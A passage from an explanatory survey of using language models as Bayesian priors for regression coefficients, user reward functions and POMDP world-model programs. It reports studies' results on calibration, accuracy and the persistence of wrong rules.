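Here zⱼ is the estimate of coefficient j from the data alone, σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of cases. If the stated means were exactly right, the squared gap would average σ²/n, so only a larger squared gap counts as evidence against the language model.

With σ² = 1 and 20 cases, σ²/n is 0.05. If the average squared gap is 0.04, τ² is zero and the regression keeps the stated means. At 0.10, τ² is 0.05 and the result lies halfway between the stated means and the data. At 0.50, it lies 90% of the way to the data.

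To measure the harm from a bad prior, Zou and Liu used a yes-or-no prediction task with randomly drawn coefficients, so the language model's answers could be right only by luck. They scored predictions by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. With 20 cases, log-loss was 0.095 higher under the language model's full prior than under a standard normal prior. Letting the data determine the prior's width reduced this harm to 0.023. The result depends on which prior is used for comparison, since the adjusted prior did no harm relative to a wider one.

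This protection has drawbacks. On the three datasets where the language model's means were helpful, its own stated widths gave errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower than widths chosen from the data. The adjusted prior can also make the regression overconfident. After 20 cases, the regression's 90% intervals contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients, so they are a poor guide to what the agent should explore.

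A mixture of two priors, one centred on the language model's means and a broad one centred on zero, limits the harm further. Bayes' rule shifts weight towards whichever prior predicted the data better, as it did for the finch experts. On the task with random coefficients, the mixture reduced the harm to 0.010. The language model's prior still had a weight of about 54%, because a few dozen cases were not enough to reject it.

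On the external problems, the mixture's error was at most 7.5% above that of the best of the four policies compared. The error of an all-or-nothing rule for trusting the language model was up to 13.9% above. None of the four policies used a zero-centred prior whose width came from the data. On the air-quality problem, the mixture had the lowest error of the four, but the published figures imply that its error was about 4% higher than with such a prior.

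### Rewards: a prior for the first customers

An agent that makes recommendations needs a prior over what a new user wants before it has seen any of that user's choices. Chajewska and Koller learned such a prior from people who had already answered the same questions, but a new service has no earlier users. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) elicits the prior from a language model instead.

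They ask about trade-offs in familiar units, because the coefficients of a reward function have no natural scale. For a choice between trains and cars, the language model states how many Swiss francs a particular traveller would pay to save an hour. If it answers 30, one minute of travel counts as much as half a franc. The researchers convert such answers into prior means and give every coefficient the same standard deviation. The probability of choosing option j is then

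exp(uⱼ) / Σ exp(uₗ)

where uⱼ is the total value of option j and the sum runs over all options. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model. Each observed choice updates the prior by Bayes' rule.

The researchers first tried to use the language model's own uncertainty. Its stated ranges were so narrow that they had to be widened by a factor of about 16 before the agent learned as fast as it did with the fixed standard deviation. Averaging eight answers per user didn't help either, as one would expect if the answers share the same errors.

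They tested the method on seven datasets about transport, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 test users in each. With no observed choices, its predictions of what people would pick were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those from a prior centred on zero. The largest gains slightly overstate the method's benefit, because on the two transport datasets the zero-centred prior did worse than random guessing. The method was more accurate than AutoElicit on three datasets and less accurate on one. On three of the seven datasets, its accuracy advantage over the zero-centred prior disappeared after a single observed choice.

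Arcanjo and colleagues express the value of the language model's prior as the number of people an analyst would have to survey to get an equally good one. It was worth between about 6 and 40 people by log-loss. By accuracy, it was worth at most about 6, except on the beer data, where it was worth about 65. The low end of the log-loss range comes from the Chinese car data, where the language model's prior had a worse log-loss than the zero-centred one and beat only surveys so small that they produced badly overconfident priors.

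On most datasets, telling the language model about the user's age, income and habits added little, so its answers mostly reflect what people in general want. If a company can survey 50 customers, the survey is usually a better source than the language model's prior, which is useful before the survey is done.

### Dynamics: a program with a wrong wall

A language model can also state how the world responds to actions. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, use one for problems in which the agent sees only part of the state, such as a maze where it can see only nearby squares. The method has four steps:

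1. The language model reads a description of the task and ten recorded demonstrations, and writes a program for the starting states, transitions, observations and rewards.
2. The computer simulates the program and scores how closely its predicted observations match the recorded ones.
3. The language model revises the program in the light of its score and worst errors, and the computer keeps the versions that score well.
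4. The agent plans with a program chosen from the best, and each new episode provides data for another revision.

The table shows how often each agent succeeded. The agents that used a program had three episodes of their own experience. DreamerV3, a neural network that learns its own model of the world, had the same demonstrations and 1,000 episodes.

| Task | Language model chooses actions directly | First program, no revision | Revised program | DreamerV3 |
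|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 97% | 30% | 100% | 95% |
| Goal in a corner | 23% | 14% | 83% | 97% |
| Lava | 10% | 8% | 83% | 39% |
| Locked door | 0% | 11% | 53% | 87% |
| Four rooms | 10% | 5% | 80% | 91% |
| Stacking blocks | 50% | 49% | 60% | 75% |

The first program alone was a poor prior on most tasks, and the gains came from checking it against data and revising it. On the four-room task, agents using first programs won only 5% of episodes, even though 40 of 49 first programs had exactly the right transitions, observations and rewards. The revisions may have helped there by improving the guess about starting positions, which was not considered when counting the 40 correct programs.

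As in the regression audit, the benefit depended on describing the task in words. Without a description, the average reward fell from 0.59 to zero on the lava task and from 0.43 to 0.13 on the four-rooms task.

The block-stacking task shows that a wrong rule can persist even after more data is collected. A gripper moves along a row of stacks and stops at the end, but a program could instead make it reappear at the other end. None of the 780 demonstration steps pushed the gripper against the end, so both programs fitted the demonstrations equally well. After the demonstrations, two of ten runs had the wrong rule and kept it through all three episodes. Three others began with a correct program but adopted the wrong rule in later revisions, and only one of these returned to the correct rule.

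Episodes with the wrong rule earned nothing, while those with a correct program earned 0.257, almost the same as with the true rules. Agents with the wrong rule had evidence of the error, since 38% of their actions changed nothing, compared with 6% for the others. But the agent acted on one program at a time and had no explicit probability for the alternative. An agent that gave both rules some probability could have updated those probabilities each time the gripper failed to reappear.

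A wrong program isn't always harmful. On the lava task, half of the runs ended with a program in which the agent can't enter lava, when in fact entering lava ends the episode. Stepping towards lava is worthless in both cases, so the best plan is the same. The runs with this error earned 0.457 on average, against 0.514 for those with a correct program. An error in the dynamics does serious damage when it makes a bad action look like the best one, as the imaginary shortcut did for the gripper.

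### Policies: asking for the action itself

An agent could skip the world model and ask the language model what to do. Six and colleagues tested this as a baseline (first column of results above). It did well in the empty room but badly on every task that required a longer plan. Limited sight does not fully explain the failures, because the language model never succeeded on the lava or locked-door tasks even when it received the full state. It did solve 97% of the block-stacking episodes under that condition.

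Arcanjo and colleagues gave the language model a user's past choices and asked it to predict the next one directly. Its predictions were never significantly more accurate than those from their prior with Bayesian updating, and were up to 18 points less accurate.

A language model's suggestions can still serve as a policy prior whose influence fades with experience, like the one in G-learning. The analyst then needs a probability for each action. The obvious method, asking the model repeatedly and counting its answers, can give an action a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. For example, if all 20 answers out of 20 are to replace the workshop's machine, "try a repair first" gets a probability of zero.

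Twenty matching answers show that the language model is consistent, but not that it is correct. If the answers' errors are as closely correlated as those in the regression audit, the analyst should count all twenty as one answer. Adding that answer to a starting count of one for each action gives a probability of two thirds for replacing and one third for repairing. The agent would then initially favour replacement, but a few successful repairs could still shift its preference to repair.
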